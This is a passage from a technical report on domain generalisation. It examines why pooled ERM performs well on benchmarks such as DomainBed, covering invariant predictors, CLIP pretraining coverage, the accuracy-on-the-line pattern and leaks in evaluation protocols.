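Pooled ERM sometimes picks the stable rule without modification. In the two-bit example, where shape is right 75% of the time, it picks the shape rule whenever colour is right between 25% and 75% of the time on the training mixture. Colour's reliability in individual domains matters only through this average. Pooled ERM also needed no modification in the earlier experiment with up to 192 random domains.

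Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, offer another explanation. They argue that large differences among the training domains push any learner, including pooled ERM, towards the invariant predictor. In their main experiment on coloured digits, colour was right 90% of the time in one training domain and either 80% or 50% in the other:

| Colour reliability in training | Pooled ERM's accuracy where colour is right 90% of the time | Accuracy where colour is right 10% of the time |
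|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 83.6% | 28.3% |
| 90% and 50% | 76.3% | 49.5% |

The model relied less on colour when the domains differed more, but changing the second domain from 80% to 50% also lowered colour's average reliability from 85% to 70%, below shape's 75%. The experiment cannot separate the two effects, but the theory supports the lower average as the explanation. Pooled ERM depends on the domains only through their mixture, so two sets of domains with the same mixture give the same predictor, however much the domains in each set differ. If colour were right 99% of the time in one domain and 71% in the other, the difference would be 28 points instead of 10, but the average would still be 85% and pooled ERM would still pick colour.

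The same applies to their regression example. The label is a stable feature plus noise of variance $b$, and an unstable feature is the label plus noise of variance $c$. Pooled least squares gives the stable feature a fraction $c/(b+c)$ of its correct weight, with $c$ averaged over the domains. With $b = 1$ and three domains where $c$ is 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2 and the fraction is 67%. With thirty domains where $c$ runs from 1 to 30, the average is 15.5 and the fraction is 94%, the same as for thirty identical domains with $c = 15.5$.

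Zheng and Teng also state a theorem that, when the domains differ enough, any estimate is close to the correct labelling rule in most of them. This cannot hold as written, because "any estimate" includes a predictor that is wrong everywhere. The theorem's inequality resembles Fano's, a standard result that bounds errors from below rather than above.

Methods that use the domain labels, such as IRM and its relatives, benefit from differences among domains because they can identify colour as unstable only if its reliability varies. Pooled ERM benefits from a new domain only if that domain makes the unstable features less useful on average.

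### The cost of ignoring unstable features

An invariant predictor discards information that may be useful. In the two-bit example, the colour rule has lower error than the invariant predictor on the training mixture and in any new domain where colour is right more than 75% of the time. The invariant predictor gives up more accuracy when the stable feature is weaker. If shape were right only 55% of the time, the invariant predictor would still have the best worst-case guarantee, but its error would be 45% in every domain.

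When the stable feature is strong, ignoring the unstable one can raise the training loss only slightly. In the variant by Kamath and colleagues where shape is right 90% of the time, ignoring colour raises the training losses from about 0.15 to 0.18 and lowers the test loss from 0.30 to 0.18. Pooled ERM has a lower loss than the predictor that ignores colour only in domains where colour is right more than about 66% of the time. A health service whose hospitals all buy the same scanners might reasonably keep scanner-dependent features, but a company that sells its classifier to hospitals with unknown equipment has more reason to drop them.

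An adaptive rule like the one described earlier, which estimates colour's reliability from unlabelled inputs, can avoid part of the cost of invariance.

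## How pooled training performs on benchmarks, and what could explain it

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared pooled ERM with eight other methods, using the same networks, data and tuning effort for each. None of the others beat pooled ERM by more than one percentage point on average, even though several of the methods described so far come with guarantees for new domains that pooled ERM lacks.

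### The DomainBed comparison

The DomainBed test suite contains seven image collections: the coloured digits, the rotated digits, PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and Terra Incognita. Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with drawings and other styles, and Terra Incognita has camera-trap pictures from four locations. Each test trains a model on all but one of a collection's domains and measures its accuracy on the remaining one. Each domain is left out in turn, and the collection's score is the average accuracy.

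Every method has settings, such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty, that a developer has to choose without data from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that this choice, like training, requires an assumption about new domains, and that a method without a rule for choosing settings is incomplete. They compared three rules. The first chooses by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, which makes sense if the hidden domain resembles them. The second holds out each training domain in turn and chooses by accuracy on the held-out domains, which makes sense if all domains come from one meta-distribution. The third chooses by accuracy on labelled images from the hidden domain, which a real developer would not have, so it serves only as a reference point. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and hidden domain, and ran the whole study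 three times, training a total of 45,900 networks.

| Data used to choose the settings | Pooled ERM | Best rival | Worst rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images, training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| Held-out training domains | 63.8% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| Images from the hidden domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 68.2% |

Pooled ERM also beat the best published results on four of the collections. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best published result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, and they don't rule out that another method could do better.

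The coloured digits have a large effect on these averages. With settings chosen on held-out images, pooled ERM scores 52.0% on them. The two-bit example suggests that this score comes from averaging very different results across domains, rather than from guessing. When the hidden domain is the one where colour is right 10% of the time, colour is reliable in the other two, so pooled ERM picks the colour rule and gets 10%. When either of the other domains is hidden, colour is right at most half the time in the training mixture, so pooled ERM picks the shape rule and gets 75%. The average over the three hidden domains is 53%.

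Choosing settings using held-out domains lowers ERM's score on the coloured digits to 34.2%, probably because the training domains can contradict each other. If colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one domain and 10% in the other, a network that learns either domain well does worse than guessing on the other, so this selection method favours settings under which the network learns almost nothing. The coloured digits account for most of the fall in ERM's overall average from 67.0% to 63.8%. The average over the other six collections falls by only 0.8 points.

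With settings chosen on the hidden domain, IRM's one clear success is on the coloured digits, where it gets 70.2% and ERM gets 58.5%, but on the other six collections it averages 1.8 points less than ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think that in those six, the domain changes how the pictures look but probably not which label belongs to a given picture. A method designed to detect changes in the relation between picture and label would then have little to detect.

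Data augmentation may have given pooled ERM some of the benefit that the rival methods were meant to provide. For all collections except the digits, every method trained on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images. If we recoloured every training image at random in the two-bit example, colour would no longer predict the label and pooled ERM would pick the shape rule. The worst-case guarantee over a set of transformations can apply here, but it requires the new domain to differ from the old ones only by those transformations. That is plausible when only the lighting changes, but not when the old domains contain photographs and the new one contains sketches, because random recolouring doesn't turn a photograph into a sketch.

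### Newer comparisons

Most recent methods start from CLIP, a network trained to match hundreds of millions of web images with their captions. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, compared a dozen methods and combinations on the five DomainBed collections that don't consist of digits. Plain pooled fine-tuning (ERM) is no longer hard to beat, since it averaged 65.5% while the best method, CLIPood, averaged 78.1%.

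However, most of the methods that beat ERM still train on pooled data. They differ from ERM by limiting how far training can move the network from its starting point or by averaging its weights over the course of training. CLIPood does both in some form, since it averages the original and fine-tuned weights. CORAL, which uses the domain labels to align features and was narrowly the best of ERM's rivals in 2020, scored 65.0%, slightly below ERM.

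Without any fine-tuning, the pretrained network picks the label whose text best matches the image. It got 71.5% this way, so ordinary fine-tuning on the training domains made it worse. In the 2020 comparison, ERM averaged 63.8% on the same five collections with an older network, so switching to CLIP raised ERM's average by less than two points.

Part of ERM's deficit may come from tuning. Teterwak and colleagues used the settings that each method's developers recommended instead of the common hyperparameter search that DomainBed requires. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, still described plain ERM as often the most accurate method on popular benchmarks. Both papers could be right if ERM is competitive with methods that use domain labels but less accurate than methods that protect a strong pretrained network.

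### Simpler predictors

Li and colleagues attribute the similar scores in DomainBed to *model complexity*. In their experiments with linear classifiers on fixed features, described earlier, the best classifiers for new domains were simpler than the best ones for known domains. In one setting, Terra Incognita with the larger feature network, the regularisation penalty selected by validation on held-out domains was roughly 250 times as strong, relative to the training loss, as the one selected by validation on held-out images.

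They then looked for the same pattern in small neural networks trained by ERM and seven other methods, with five random settings each. They measured complexity by the size of the weights and how far the weights had moved during training. The relationship between complexity and accuracy in new domains was similar across methods. Networks saved at different stages of a single ERM run covered about the same range of accuracy as the other methods, about 6 points on PACS. So when training stops could matter as much as which method is used.

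This seems to conflict with DomainBed, where validation on held-out images did better. Li and colleagues attribute the conflict to DomainBed's hyperparameter search, since 20 random settings are few for a deep network. The coloured digits are another possible reason, because they produce most of the difference in ERM's average and Li and colleagues did not use them.

The two-level bound is the relevant guarantee, and it correctly predicts that new domains call for simpler predictors. But Li and colleagues do not test its assumption that the domains are a random sample. Even if that assumption held, the three training domains in PACS would be too few to give a useful bound.

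Complexity also can't explain why a simple predictor does well. A linear classifier on raw pixels is simple, but it would be poor at recognising a giraffe in a cartoon. The classifiers of Li and colleagues worked because a pretrained network had already turned the images into useful features. The bound takes these features as given, regardless of which images the network learned them from.

### Test domains that pretraining already covered

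A network that has seen millions of sketches on the web may do well on the sketches in PACS without having learned anything general from the training domains. To check for this, Teterwak and colleagues measured how closely the pretrained network already matched each test image with its label. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors, and the *alignment score* is the cosine of the angle between an image's vector and that of a text naming its label, such as "a photo of a dog". They computed the score before fine-tuning and split the test images at 0.21. They left out images below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text.

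| Method | High alignment | Low alignment | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| Pooled ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Training on the test domain too | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Low-alignment images are harder for every method, including a network trained on the test domain, so the comparison in the last row matters. CLIPood is 6.3 points behind that network on high-alignment images and 18.7 points behind on the rest. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what the network learned in pretraining.

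Much of the shortfall comes from Terra Incognita, a dataset of camera-trap photographs. Without it, CLIPood averages 90.0% on high-alignment images, almost the same as the 90.4% of the network that also trained on the test domain. On Terra Incognita's high-alignment images, CLIPood gets 63.5% and the other network gets 93.4%. Recognizing a half-hidden bobcat at night seems to require information that neither web images nor photographs from other camera locations provide.

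We can't tell from an alignment score where the network learned the connection. Teterwak and colleagues also measured how closely each test image resembled its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data, but this similarity predicted accuracy less well than the alignment score did. To find out whether having a style in the pretraining data matters, researchers would have to remove that style and train again.

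Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, did this. They labelled 19,000 web images as natural, as renditions (such as paintings, sketches and graphics) or as ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort about 200 million more. They set a strict threshold to keep almost all renditions out of the natural set, which left 57 million images. Then they trained a CLIP network from scratch on these images and compared it with networks trained on equally large sets that contained renditions. They tested all of them on benchmark images from which they had removed the wrong styles:

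| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The network trained without renditions is as accurate as the others on natural images, so its training set was not worse in general. On renditions, it is less than half as accurate. This ratio stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that adding only natural images would not close the gap. Natural images did help a little, since networks trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

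An earlier study removed near-copies of the test images from the web data and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues show that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, about 11 million, were renditions such as sketches. Sketches were therefore still not a new domain for CLIP, even though copies of particular test sketches had been removed.

If pretraining covers the test domain, the ordinary guarantee for a training mixture applies to it, and no theory of unseen domains is needed. This is the one explanation for which researchers have directly checked part of the assumption, by counting renditions in the data. But the bound is weak. Renditions make up at least 7.9% of the web images, which guarantees only that the risk on them is at most about 13 times the risk on the whole mixture. The guarantee also applies only to the pretraining task, matching images to captions, and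 fine-tuning can undo what the network learned from it, as the ERM results show.

### Accuracy that rises in both places

Perhaps ERM does well because whatever improves accuracy on the training domains also improves it elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many types and compared each one's accuracy on familiar and new data. They rescaled the accuracies with the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the models often lay almost exactly on a straight line:

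| Familiar data | New data | Share of variation explained by the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new collection made the same way | 99.7% |
| ImageNet | A new collection made the same way | 99.6% |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 98.4% |
| Camera traps, pretrained models | New cameras | 88.1% |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 53.6% |

Accuracy was usually lower on the new data, sometimes by a lot, but the models ranked in roughly the same order. In detailed tests on several of the data sets, larger training sets, longer training and different settings moved models along the line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the new data, but not off it. This pattern would explain why validation on the training domains works on many benchmarks, and why methods that trade accuracy on those domains for stability gain nothing. It also fits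 Vedantam and colleagues' finding that source error predicted test error better than the distance bounds did.

The tumour slides are an exception. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The spread remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation reduced it considerably but did not remove it, and pretraining on ImageNet did not make the two accuracies correlate more closely. The pattern also broke down when they added some kinds of artificial noise to images. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that noisy labels together with irrelevant features can break it too.

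Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the straight lines. If a feature helps in training but hurts in the new domain, models that rely on it more should do better in training and worse in the new domain. They derive conditions under which a new domain exposes this reliance and prove that the straight line then disappears. Most of the leading data sets they examined still show the line, so in their view these benchmarks do not test for misleading features. *Spawrious* (2023) likewise describes the DomainBed collections, apart from the coloured digits, as not being about misleading correlations. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a failure that such benchmarks could miss, in which a network learned to recognise collapsed lungs from chest tubes, which doctors insert only after the diagnosis.

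In the two-bit example, the relationship between accuracy on the training mixture and accuracy in the test domain depends on which models one compares. If they differ only in how often they follow colour instead of shape, each point gained on the mixture comes with a loss of 6.5 points in the test domain. Suppose instead that all the models follow colour on 20% of the inputs they don't guess on, and differ only in how often they guess. Their accuracies then lie on a rising line, from 50% in both for a model that always guesses to 77% on the mixture and 62% in the test domain for one that never guesses. A model that never guessed and ignored colour would get 75% in the test domain, so using colour lowers test accuracy even though the two accuracies rise together. A rising line is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark contains no misleading features, unless the models differ in how much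 they use such features.

A rising line for the whole test set can also hide parts of it where the opposite is true. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per data set and searched for test examples on which the models with higher familiar accuracy did worse. They used some of the models for the search and others to confirm the result. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

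| Data set | Test examples | Largest subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Tumour slides, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set but −0.60 in the subset of patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, where models that were better overall tended to do worse. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets of the same sizes and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong.

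Label errors could still explain the results on some of the smaller subsets. A better model is more likely to give the true label of a mislabelled image, which then counts as a mistake. Teterwak and colleagues removed 12% of the images in VLCS because their low alignment scores indicated frequent label errors. The chest X-ray subset is too large for label errors to be the main cause.

When researchers build a misleading feature into the data, pooled ERM fails as the theory predicts. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added an artificial correlation to medical data and reversed it in the test domain. With an extreme correlation, ERM did worse than chance. Other methods did better, but still far worse than a model trained without the correlation.

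No theorem in this report predicts a straight line. The closest guarantee assumes stable labels and a bounded density ratio, in which case lowering excess risk on the mixture also lowers the upper bound on excess risk in the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider stable labels likely for most of DomainBed, but they did not measure this. A bounded ratio between photographs and sketches is implausible. Miller and colleagues propose a theory for Gaussian data in which the line depends on how the covariance of the inputs changes. Covariance is, as their theory implies, one reason why some artificial noise breaks the pattern, but they present the theory only as a starting point.

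### Leaks in the evaluation

Some of ERM's apparent success may come from how researchers run the tests. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu et al., 2023) describes two ways information about the test domain can leak into the results: pretraining on ImageNet and choosing settings by their performance on the test domain.

ImageNet consists mainly of photographs, so photographs are not really a new domain for a network pretrained on it. The DomainBed scores are consistent with this concern. On PACS, pooled ERM scored 97.8% when photographs were the hidden domain, 88.1% for paintings, 79.1% for sketches and 78.0% for cartoons. On Office-Home, it scored 77.3% for photographs and 53.4% for clip art. But photographs may also be easier to recognise, and only training without ImageNet would separate the two effects. Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch for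 this reason, though that would make the test less like practice, where developers use the best pretrained network they can get.

How settings are chosen can change the ranking of methods. Choosing them with labels from the hidden domain raised ERM's average by 1.9 points and IRM's by 3.2, which put IRM ahead. A paper that tuned IRM this way but tuned ERM on held-out images from the training domains would report a 2.2-point advantage for IRM, although IRM was a point behind when both were tuned on the held-out images.

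Uniform convergence gives a guarantee for this kind of leak. Using 1,000 random labelled images from the hidden domain to choose among 20 trained networks is ERM over a class of 20 predictors. By the finite-class bound, all 20 measured accuracies are within 5.8 percentage points of the true accuracies on that domain, with 95% confidence. The bound assumes the images are a random sample, which they are because the experimenter splits them at random. But this is ordinary learning from the new domain, which domain generalisation does not allow.

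These explanations can all be partly right. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) splits the error in new domains into components and finds that the largest component varies with the method, the data set and the length of training. An explanation that holds for PACS may therefore not hold for camera-trap images.

### One held-out domain is one observation

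A test on a hidden domain measures the risk in that domain precisely. With the 3,929 sketches of PACS, the measured accuracy is within about 2.2 points of the truth at 95% confidence, if the sketches are independent draws. But for a claim about new domains, the sample size is one. Even if the domain were a random draw, one success would show with 95% confidence only that the predictor fails in at most 95% of domains.

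Holding out each of the four styles in turn produces four predictors, each trained on different domains and tested once. Even if we treated the results as four independent successes of one predictor, that predictor could still fail in 53% of new domains. The average score can also look reassuring when a developer's domain resembles the one with the worst score. On the coloured digits, for example, an average near 50% comes from two scores near 75% and one near 10%.
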